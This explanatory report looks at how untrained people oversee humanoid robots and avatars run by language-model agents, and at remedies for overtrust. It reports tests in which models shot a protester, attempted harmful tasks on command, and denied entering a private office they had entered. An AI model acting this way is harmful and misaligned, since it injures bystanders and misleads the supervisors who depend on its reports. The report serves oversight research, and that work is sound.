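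Four days is still a short time. Pepper was new to most of the people who have met it in a laboratory, and Heyselaar's failed replication suggests that social responses to a technology may fade as it becomes familiar. If they do, people might come to see a robot's interruptions as faults rather than insults, and would judge an expressive robot much as they judge a motionless one. A better test would be to have people share an office with the same talking machine for a year, while someone keeps a separate record of its errors.

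## Language-model agents in human-like bodies and their untrained supervisors

People who share a home or workplace with a talking robot are often the only ones who can stop it when it goes wrong. Some of these robots now run on language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to take actions as well as produce text. For example, the same agent may be able to recommend a soup and control the robot's arm to lift the pan.

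### Who runs the robots and who watches them

At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind unveiled Gemini Robotics 2, a version of its Gemini model for controlling robots. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes how the model controls a five-fingered hand on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. Language models that were not built for robots can do some of this too. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of a range of bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot.

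Radka, Layne and Cakmak note in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* that 1X, Figure and Tesla all advertise humanoids for the home. A language model doesn't always control these robots. According to Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, human workers operate them remotely for now. An owner may therefore not know whether software or a stranger in another country is controlling the robot.

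Language models also speak through avatars, such as the virtual humans in Wen and colleagues' study of emotional support, or the office assistants Johan and Johanna. An avatar can't physically injure anyone, but the agent behind it may be able to send an email or pay a bill. These actions happen away from the avatar on the screen, so a person can't monitor the agent just by watching the avatar.

The people supervising a human-like robot are often just those who happen to be nearby. Monash University's *Home helper robots* describes a planned study of about 18 households with home robots, including older adults and families with young children. It also mentions Abi, a companion robot for Australian aged care, where staff and residents would be the ones to notice a problem. In shops and restaurants, the supervisors would be employees, few of whom expected to have to restrain a robot when they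 took the job.

### From watching to stopping

Oversight means watching an AI system's actions, noticing errors and stopping or correcting them in time. Suppose a humanoid robot helps a bookkeeper's elderly father while she works at the kitchen table. If it puts two pills in his cup, she has to be looking and notice that there are two. She then has to judge whether that is a mistake, since his doctor may have changed the dose. If it is, she has to stop the robot before he swallows them.

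A robot's actions are harder to judge than a chatbot's, because the same movement can be right in one situation and dangerous in another. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

A simple formula shows how these steps combine:

missed errors = errors × (1 − watching × noticing × stopping)

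Watching is the share of errors that happen while the supervisor is looking. Noticing is the share of these that she recognises as errors, so it includes judging whether something is wrong. Stopping is the share of recognised errors that she halts or corrects in time. An error that she doesn't stop in time counts as missed, even if she foresaw it.

The numbers here are invented. The robot makes 5 errors in every 100 tasks, and the bookkeeper recognises 70% of the errors she sees and stops 90% of the ones she recognises. In the left column she watches closely, and in the right column the robot's voice and manner have persuaded her that she can get on with her work.

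| Per 100 tasks | Watches 80% | Watches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 5 |
| Errors while she is looking | 4 | 3 |
| Recognised | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Stopped in time | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Missed | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The supervisor misses a quarter more errors, although the robot is no worse. Even if she never looked away, she would miss nearly two of the robot's five errors, because she doesn't recognise every error she sees. Missed errors would return to their earlier level if she recognised 93% of the errors she saw, or if the robot made four errors instead of five. A modest improvement in the model could therefore offset a large loss of attention, and a modest deterioration could double the increase in missed errors.

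The formula treats a dropped spoon and a double dose of medicine as equally serious. It ignores needless interventions, so a supervisor who stopped the robot every time it moved would get a perfect score. It also doesn't account for the fact that the share of errors a supervisor sees can differ from the share of time she spends watching. If she looks up whenever the robot picks up a knife, she may catch most of the dangerous errors while watching very little.

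### One body, several models

One reason to expect worse oversight is that people can't see the model controlling a robot. They can see the robot's body, which helps them estimate its strength and reach but not the model's judgement.

In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five language models in control of the same simulated delivery robot, which had several tools, including a gun. At each step the model received a picture from the robot's camera. Its only job was to deliver a package, but something unrelated happened on the way.

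In one scene, a protester blocked a warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

One could at least argue for shooting a man who is beating somebody, but not for shooting a protester to deliver a parcel. "Never" also needs some caution, because a model that shoots one time in ten has about a 4% chance of not shooting in thirty runs. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 21 out of 30 and zero. A bystander could not have told which model was running the robot by looking at it.

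Nobody supervised these runs, and a supervisor probably wouldn't have helped. In one recorded run, GPT-5.6 turned, saw the beating and fired immediately. When an action takes a fraction of a second and can't be undone, the stopping term in the formula is close to zero, so watching more attentively makes little difference.

Similar evidence comes from real hardware, though the robot was a pair of arms on a table, not a humanoid. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes RoboHarm, a test by the evaluation company Robocurve. Robocurve gave each of three models five harmful instructions twenty times, including instructions to stab a baby doll, put a canister of compressed air on a stove and mix bleach with ammonia.

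GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful task in 97% of trials, with a success rate of 62%. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted it in 80%, with a success rate of 34%. MolmoAct2, a model built specifically for robots, never refused the task but had a success rate of only 6%. It was less dangerous than the others because it was clumsy, which isn't a sign of good judgement. Downing (2026) notes in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the testers used no jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

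RoboHarm measured obedience to bad instructions, which is a different problem from mistakes in carrying out good ones. Such obedience becomes an oversight problem when the person giving the instruction is a child, a visitor or someone with dementia, and the person responsible is in another room.

A supervisor who can't tell models apart can't watch the less reliable ones more closely. Suppose a care home has two identical-looking humanoids, one for mornings and one for afternoons. One makes 1 error per 100 tasks and the other makes 9. If a carer watches each of them 80% of the time, and notices and stops errors at the same rates as before, she misses about 5.0 errors by the time each robot has done 100 tasks. If she knew which was which, she could watch the better one 60% of the time and the worse one all the time, and miss about 4.0 with no extra watching. The owner of a single robot could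 have the same difficulty after a software update replaces the model inside a body she has come to trust.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A supervisor can try to judge how sensible the robot is by talking to it. This worked to some extent with early language models, because their answers were often alarming in themselves.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots from December 2023 without using a physical robot. They asked each model to imagine that it controlled a robot with arms, and to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible. The tasks included 31 harmful ones, such as theft and blackmail. Four of these were also impossible to do properly, such as sorting criminals from non-criminals by appearance.

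| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A single failure in any column was enough to fail a model, so all four failed. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reported this in November 2025, when the paper appeared in a journal. Although every model failed, there was a tenfold difference between them in the first column.

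The "feasible" columns are also weaker evidence than they seem. Stealing is feasible for a robot with arms, so a model that rated it feasible might have been describing the task accurately without approving of it. The acceptability ratings don't have this problem. All four chatbots accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids. All four rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted taking pictures of a shower room every fifteen minutes, which is sexual predation described without the term.

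Each model answered each prompt once, and all four are long out of date. Current models give much better answers, but good written answers don't guarantee good behavior in control of a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written hypotheticals, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

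Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of what would happen in a real kitchen. For oversight, the important result is the gap between the model's words and the robot's actions. A parent who asked such a model whether toddlers should have knives would get an excellent answer, but it would be evidence mainly of how well the model writes. The same answer from a babysitter would be some evidence of safe behaviour, because a person who knows the rule can generally also recognise a toddler and a knife.

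Older models had the same gap in a more obvious form. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in physical jobs, put language models in charge of an office robot. The company's *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a robot that could solve mathematics problems beyond anyone in the office but kept driving off the stairs. The best model completed the butter-passing task 40% of the time, against 95% for human operators, according to eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum*. Models have improved since then, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Astra beat specialised robot models at handling objects. Owners have less reason to watch a robot that always speaks well and is nearly always right than one that shows its limits by driving off the stairs.

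A supervisor who wasn't watching would naturally ask the robot what it had done. In the formula, asking is a substitute for watching that takes less effort, but it works only if the answers are true, and they may not be. In 62 of 100 runs of another simulation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

### People who don't want a humanoid

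Many people become wary when they see a talking humanoid, although the argument so far assumes that they relax. In *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, Koetsier (2026) summarises a survey in which 78% of people were detractors who saw humanoids as more threatening than helpful. People who feel threatened by a robot will presumably monitor it.

People who depend on robots can be even warier. Maya Cakmak, a robotics professor at the University of Washington, asked a panel of people with experience of assistive robots about humanoids, and none of them wanted one. One panellist's concern became the title of a PC Gamer article, *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'*. In Cakmak's studies, people kept imagining hazards, such as a humanoid tripping or running out of battery, even after the researchers told them to assume the robots were safe.

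Radka and colleagues' questionnaires, with 76 people, suggest that wariness depends on the job. Participants saw generated pictures of a humanoid and of a special-purpose machine doing each of eight household tasks for an older adult. In the study with 40 people, these were some of the preferences:

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose machine | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
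| Medications | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

The overall preference for special-purpose machines was slight in this study but larger in the other, at 58% against about 36%. Participants don't seem to have assumed that a human shape brings general ability, since they preferred a stairlift to being carried upstairs. They were keener on the humanoid for jobs that people do with their hands. Those jobs include cooking and dressing, where a mistake could cause a burn or a twisted arm. Even if people relax about a humanoid only when it seems to suit the job, they may therefore relax during some tasks where it could injure them.

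Wariness may also fade once people meet a humanoid. In Koetsier's summary, 88% of the people who had met one called the experience positive, and their intention to buy one was three times as high. The meeting may not have changed their minds, since people who already like robots may be more likely to seek them out. But if meeting a humanoid does reassure people, the survey's 78% is a poor guide to how owners will behave, because owners see theirs every day. Buyers are also unlikely to come from the most suspicious part of the population.

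No known experiment has tested whether people watch a humanoid more closely because it could physically hurt them. It seems reasonable that they would, since a machine as heavy as a person can fall on somebody, while a wrong answer about a receipt only costs some money. The evacuation studies are discouraging, however, because students followed a robot towards danger they could see and hear, and they followed a humanoid more than a plainer robot.

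### When watching isn't enough

A robot is also harder to stop when it is dangerous. In April 2026, a humanoid performing at a university in Xi'an pulled a student into an embrace, and staff had to separate them, though the student was unhurt. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* that the robot's supplier blamed possible radio interference from drones. In March, a dancing robot at a California restaurant scattered plates and food, and a humanoid at another performance in China struck a child.

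Ticong does not report that a language model controlled any of these robots. They are still useful as cases of oversight because each robot was performing for an audience, so inattention was hardly the problem, and nobody needed training to see that something was wrong. In Xi'an, staff intervened within moments, but only after the robot had hold of the student.

Anthropic describes a near miss in which volunteers programming a robot dog with Claude's help told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, when another team's table was less than five metres away. The volunteers had made the arithmetic mistake themselves. Anyone trying to prevent a collision had less than five seconds to see the robot coming, realise it wouldn't turn, and reach it or its controls.

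The panellist who said she or he could not escape the robot would have had no chance to stop it. Someone who can't move away from a robot may not be able to reach a stop button either. Such a person could be wary enough to watch the robot all the time and still barely reduce the number of errors that go uninterrupted.

Software can do part of the work of stopping a robot. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. This rule is sensible for a warehouse, but it would prevent a robot from helping someone put on a jumper. Care at home is mostly done at close range, so the software has to make the harder judgement of which contact is wrong, and the person in the room still has to stop the robot if the software fails to.

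### A body that is easy to read

A human-like body could also help a supervisor, because people are practised at reading each other's movements. If someone looks at a pan, turns towards it and opens a hand, everyone in the kitchen knows what they will do about a second before they do it. A humanoid that moved in the same order would give its supervisor the same warning, which a box with an arm might not. In the formula, this would raise both noticing and stopping.

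Speech could give even more warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a robot that can explain its approach while it acts and that people can redirect in everyday language. The bookkeeper would hear "I'm getting his two tablets" before the robot moved any tablets, and she could object without knowing anything about robots.

Both benefits depend on the cue matching the robot's plan. In the drone experiments it didn't, because the humanoid turned its head towards photographs it couldn't process. A robot that looked at a pan because its designers found the gesture charming, while its arm reached for the kettle, would be harder to supervise than one with no head. Spoken explanations carry the same risk, as Fable's denials show.

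How much a readable body would help also depends on the kind of mistake. A supervisor can tell from the body that the robot is about to pour, but not that the cup contains bleach or that the tablets belong to somebody else.

### What training changes

Researchers have begun to compare how novices and experts supervise robots, and novices are not simply too trusting. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked vehicle explore four tunnels and run into trouble in each, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the vehicle to drive to. The researchers had recorded the vehicle's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened.

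The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the 5 with a lot. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the vehicle stalling or coming close to a wall. More experienced people knew that the vehicle sometimes freed itself, so they waited until nearer the moment when it had truly failed. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2013 study with a similar result, in which novices issued stop commands more often.

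The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to treat each person's four tunnels as independent results, as if 108 people had taken part, and the most experienced group had only five people. But if novices do step in early, that would make a robot safer in a kitchen, where it is dangerous to wait and see whether it corrects its own mistake with a pan of hot oil. It would also make the robot less useful, because an owner who keeps interrupting it saves little effort over cooking herself.

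Oversight was also easier in the tunnels than it would be in a home. Participants had nothing else to do, so they watched close to 100% of the time, and a vehicle stuck against a wall is obviously in trouble. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a supervisor who is answering emails while a robot makes a mistake that is hard to notice. The vehicle also had no face, voice or human shape that might have encouraged participants to wait before intervening.

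A person who notices a problem may still not know how to fix it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using a browser game in which people acted on a robot's written request for help. They might have to drive the robot somewhere, fetch an object or connect two parts. The "experts" were participants who saw extra information, such as the names of the parts, and the "novices" saw the same scene without it. Neither group had any special training.

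| Who wrote the request | Success with the information | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 47.9% |
| Language models | 73.9% | 57.5% |

The two rows come from separate studies, so they don't prove that language models write better requests. Within each row, the same requests worked much less well for people who lacked the information. A request to connect the "Vornak" to something is useless to a person who can't see which part has that name, and novices succeeded more often when requests also described a part's colour or shape. Some of an untrained supervisor's apparent lack of skill may therefore come from not having the parts labelled. The game also began after the robot had asked for help, which a robot can do only if it has detected its own failure, so one that doesn't detect that it is holding a knife out to a toddler won't ask.

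Supervisors' beliefs about who controls a robot can also affect how they judge it. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort casualties after a disaster, with hints from a robot. Some were told that a person was operating the robot remotely, and others that it ran on AI and was either their collaborator or their competitor. Those who believed a person was operating it learned the most and found its intentions clearest. Those who believed it was an AI collaborator were more inclined to blame it for failures.

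Hansol Rheem, who led the study, suggests that people expect too much of an autonomous robot and then discount its advice when it disappoints them. The groups also differed in the role they gave the robot, which could explain part of the result. The robot's body was the same for everyone, so the differences came from what people believed was controlling it. If the same is true of home humanoids, which combine software with remote workers, many owners will supervise their robots based on a guess about which is in control.

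### The experiment that is missing

The central claim, that a human-like body makes untrained people worse at overseeing a language-model agent, is an inference. We found no experiment that varies how human such a robot looks and measures whether people step in. The inference combines results about ratings, advice and evacuation with results about how language models behave in robots. It could fail because supervising a robot differs from handing it a decision by taking its advice. A supervisor knows that her job is to catch mistakes, and that knowledge alone might keep her watching.

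Researchers could test the claim without a dangerous robot by recording household tasks in advance, as Jiang and colleagues did with their tunnels, and playing them back on several bodies with the same arms and speed. Some bodies would have a head, torso and face and others would not, with at least two of each so that the result wouldn't depend on one odd-looking robot. Half of the robots of each kind would talk about what they were doing and half would work in silence, because in Holbrook and colleagues' online drone experiment a talking device had as much influence as a talking humanoid. That finding suggests that speech may reduce watching more than a human shape does.

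The participants would have no training in robotics and would do their own paid work at the same table as the robot, so watching it would take time from that work. Eye tracking would measure watching, a "that looks wrong" button would measure noticing and judging, and a separate stop button would measure stopping. The robot's mistakes would range from obvious ones, such as dropping a plate, to ones that are hard to notice, such as putting salt in the sugar jar. The robot would also do some things that look odd but are correct, to identify supervisors who stop everything.

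If the invented figures for the bookkeeper were accurate, people would stop 50% of errors with one kind of robot and 38% with the other. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 240 errors with each kind, or 24 people per group who each saw ten. Some people are surely more watchful than others across all ten errors, so the study would need perhaps twice as many participants. Most robotics laboratories could run a study of that size. Repeating it after participants had lived with the robot for three months would be harder, but it would also be more useful because the wary ones might have stopped looking for errors by then.

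## Ways to bring trust back into line

The easiest way to correct misplaced trust is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. Designers can also show people which answers to doubt, have them think about the problem before they see the advice, let them practise on cases where the system fails, or remove the human-like features. Most of the evidence comes from systems that give advice on a screen, and much less comes from robots that carry out physical tasks.

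### Warnings

In the most worrying robot experiments, people deferred to each robot more than half of the time despite being warned. The robot in the drone experiments said that it might make mistakes, and the robot on the virtual campus got lost twice and admitted that it was confused. These warnings clearly weren't enough, but the experiments can't show whether they reduced deference, because every participant received one.

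A general warning doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. If it works at all, it may just make them reject more answers, right and wrong alike. That is the reverse of the effect of a face that makes people accept more of both. If the software is right about 70 of every 100 receipts, the bookkeeper would make four fewer correct decisions per 100 after a ten-point drop in acceptance. With yes-or-no advice, such a warning helps only if the software is wrong more than half the time or if the warning prompts her to check answers before rejecting them.

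A specific warning can work better than a general one. Carter and colleagues told students that their ship adviser was "not 100% accurate" and in which weather it was less reliable. Over the first sixteen ships, students whose adviser had an uninformative voice already averaged a d-prime of about 1.6, where zero means no ability to tell right advice from wrong. They got feedback from the first ship onwards, so we can't attribute all of this ability to the warning, but sixteen ships gave them little time to find the pattern unaided. Telling the bookkeeper "It often misreads handwriting" should likewise help more than "AI can make mistakes".

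### Confidence figures

Information about the receipt in front of her would be even better, such as the probability that the answer is right. This probability must be accurate, so that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right, and it must differ between good answers and bad ones.

Suppose the software is right about 45 of 50 printed receipts and 25 of 50 handwritten ones, or 70 in all. The bookkeeper finds every error in the receipts she checks. She could check the 50 receipts with the lowest percentages, or every receipt marked below 80%.

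| Figures shown (printed / handwritten) | Errors found by checking the lowest 50 | Errors found by checking all below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 15 | 30, but she checks all 100 |
| 90% / 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 98% / 90% | 25 | 0 |

The figures in the first row are accurate on average, but using them to choose which receipts to check is no better than picking at random. The figures in the last row are far too high, but they rank the receipts correctly, so she can use them to decide which to check first. They would still mislead her badly about whether to check any. A firm can test the figures by tallying how often answers at each level are right, and it should repeat the test whenever the software changes.

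Unlike the ship adviser's informative voice, a real confidence figure will sometimes be high for a wrong answer. A bookkeeper who has learned to rely on the figure will be least likely to check such an answer.

### Reasons that people can check

Explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as they did in the experiment with language models. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research as showing that people check advice when checking is easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it.

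A paragraph on the tax treatment of entertainment gives the bookkeeper more to read and no quick way to check it. If the software highlights the "birthday cake" line on the restaurant bill, she can see the problem immediately. *AI Watchdog* also describes a system that split a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which made the results easier to verify and steer.

Showing only part of the reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest, seems to work less well than showing all of it. In one study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

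### Signs of malfunction

A machine that detects its own fault can tell people about it or stop. Most people were still willing to follow the campus robot after it said it was confused, but everyone escaped or hid when the robot announced an emergency and shut down. The two cases differ in more than the signal, because people can't follow a robot that isn't moving. A robot that detects it is lost should stop guiding people for that reason, and because an apology leaves them to decide what the fault means while they are frightened.

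This works only for faults that the machine can detect.

### Committing to an answer first

**Cognitive forcing functions** interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. The best-known kind hides the advice until the person has given an answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, such features reduce automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice without thinking) more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions.

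Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. The drone experiments are also discouraging, although they weren't testing a remedy. Every student committed to an answer before the robot spoke, but they still usually gave way when it disagreed.

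Answering first shows people where they disagree with the software, but what they do about those disagreements matters more. Suppose the bookkeeper alone would be right about 80 of 100 receipts and the software about 70, and that their errors are unrelated. They will both be right about 56 receipts, both be wrong about 6, and disagree about the other 38. If she looks up the rule whenever they disagree, and finds the right answer, she ends with 94 correct decisions. If she gives way every time, she ends with 70, which is 10 fewer than she would get alone.

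If the bookkeeper has to judge all 100 receipts before seeing the advice, the software saves her no time. She could do this for a random ten, which would help her estimate how accurate the software is, but those ten would contain only about three of its 30 errors.

People may also dislike the measures that reduce overreliance. In work by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the most effective measures were often the ones that people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

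Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment tested a gentler method with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, and a second answered short questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, but participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. A company that surveyed its users to choose between these designs would therefore probably pick the less effective one. Asking both sets of questions seemed no better than asking one, and was possibly worse.

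### Practice that includes failures

People can't learn when a machine fails if they see no failures during training. Suppose a home robot makes an error in one task out of twenty. A new owner who practises with it for twenty tasks has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors. A trainer would have to introduce some deliberately and then tell the owner how rare errors really are. Otherwise, the owner might later reject good work.

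Practice can gradually remove the effect of a human-like cue on trust. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more than robots without them, until they better understood what the robots could do.

But people don't always learn to predict failures by seeing them. Everyone in the ship experiment saw the adviser fail dozens of times, but only the students who heard the informative voice clearly improved.

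The failures people see also need to resemble the ones that matter. People who had watched a robot get lost on the way to a meeting room still followed it through smoke, perhaps because they didn't think finding a room had much to do with finding an exit. A family practising with a humanoid should see it pick up the wrong medicine bottle, filled with harmless sweets, not just drop a sock.

### Plainer machines

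Designers can also remove human-like features, though how much this helps depends on the task. A less human-like robot led fewer people into danger on the virtual campus, but plainer versions made little or no difference in the online drone experiment and the ship experiment.

A plainer design might keep some people from following dangerous guidance, but most of the problem would remain. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to remove the emojis and compliments, since a warm manner made people more likely to agree with wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

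Carter and colleagues report that another researcher strongly advises against giving robots a human form, to avoid overtrust, and wants people to see automation only as a tool. Carter and colleagues partly disagree, because the informative voice they used was a human-like feature. They advise designers to decide what useful information a human-like feature will convey before adding it. A designer following this advice would leave out a purely decorative smile but might have a robot glance towards the object it is about to pick up.

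Making a system less human-like has drawbacks too. Some people won't use a system they find cold, so they miss its good advice along with the bad. Speech also helps people who can't see a screen or whose hands are busy. A flat, factual voice would keep most of that benefit without the charm, but most of these experiments were too short to show whether people would put up with it for long.

### What European law requires

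The European Union's AI Act deals with overreliance in two places. Article 14 requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
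- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the deadlines in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

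Awareness of automation bias works much like a general warning, so the evidence suggests it is probably the least useful item on the list. Knowing the system's particular limits and being able to stop it should help more. The article also covers only people assigned to oversee a system, which leaves out, for example, a woman whose father has a robot in his kitchen. It doesn't mention faces, voices or bodies, although a provider could hardly enable people to remain aware of overreliance while designing a robot to make them less watchful.

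Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers many more systems. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and avatars among the systems covered. They describe the duty's purpose as helping people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

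### Why "this is an AI" may not be enough

The guidelines require a notice that people are dealing with something artificial. The notice doesn't have to include how often the system is wrong, so it can correct a mistaken belief about what the system is without correcting one about its ability.

A notice that a system is an AI should help when someone trusts its advice because she thinks a qualified accountant is typing it, but someone who already knows she is using software learns nothing new from the notice. Nobody in the drone or evacuation experiments took the robot for a person, and participants in the online drone experiment rated the robot's ability at the task above their own. People who generally consider machines more reliable than humans might even trust a system more after reading that it is an AI.

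The exception for obvious cases may mean that a plain robot needs no notice, because the guidelines treat visible mechanical parts as making a robot's artificial nature more obvious and close imitation of a living thing as making it less so. That is sensible if the danger is that people will mistake a robot for a living thing. But people can also trust a plain robot too much. About half of those who met the plainer robot on the virtual campus followed it towards gunfire or flames.

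The European Commission expects more than one notice in riskier settings, including health and financial advice and AI companions, but warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. Providers could help users judge an assistant's competence by adding a fact about its performance to these reminders, such as "This assistant misreads about half of handwritten receipts." The Commission doesn't ask for this in its guidelines.

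### China's rules on human-like services

China has rules specifically for human-like AI, but they mainly address emotional dependence. According to 贾 and 龙's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), the country's internet regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025. It covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users. The final version applies only to sustained emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation.

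Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the rules exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) adds that such services are excluded only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. A program that teaches fractions may therefore fall under the rules if a lonely pupil also regularly confides in it.

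Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI service, not a person. They must also remind people who have used the service for more than two hours without a break, and show pop-up messages to those who seem to be growing dependent. These measures have the same limitation as the European notice, because they give users no information about how accurate the service is. A user can accept a bad answer in the first five minutes, long before the two-hour reminder appears.

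Two of the prohibitions are more relevant to the problem of wrong advice. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that services may not pander excessively to users or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions. The ban on excessive pandering could restrain the kind of flattery that accompanied successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. However, the rules would not normally cover receipt software with a pleasant face, because it is a work assistant.

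Other Chinese measures include draft rules on digital virtual humans and a set of standards for humanoid robots that covers physical safety and responsibility (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

### When engagement is the aim

Designers have good reason to use human-like features in services that only help people who keep using them, such as therapy programs and AI tutors. 郭 reports that even the Chinese rules encourage human-like services for looking after children, keeping older people company and supporting people with special needs.

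Human-like features don't always increase engagement. The virtual humans in Wen and colleagues' small study of emotional support scored slightly below a voice alone, and Carter and colleagues cite a study in which human-like features reduced trust in a computer tutor. Engagement can also go too far. Xinhua describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in China, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The survey can't show that AI caused this preference, but a designer who measured success by hours of use would count these children as successes. A better measure would be whether patients recover or pupils learn.

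Misplaced trust is also hardest to correct in teaching, because a pupil usually knows too little to notice the tutor's mistakes. But one remedy, having people work out an answer before they see the AI's, suits teaching better than other work. It would defeat the purpose of the bookkeeper's software, whereas a pupil is there to work out answers. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novice programmers had to set out their reasoning before an AI system gave them any code. This kept them mentally engaged and prevented passive copying. However warm an AI tutor is about a pupil's effort, it could still require her to write down an answer before it shows its own.
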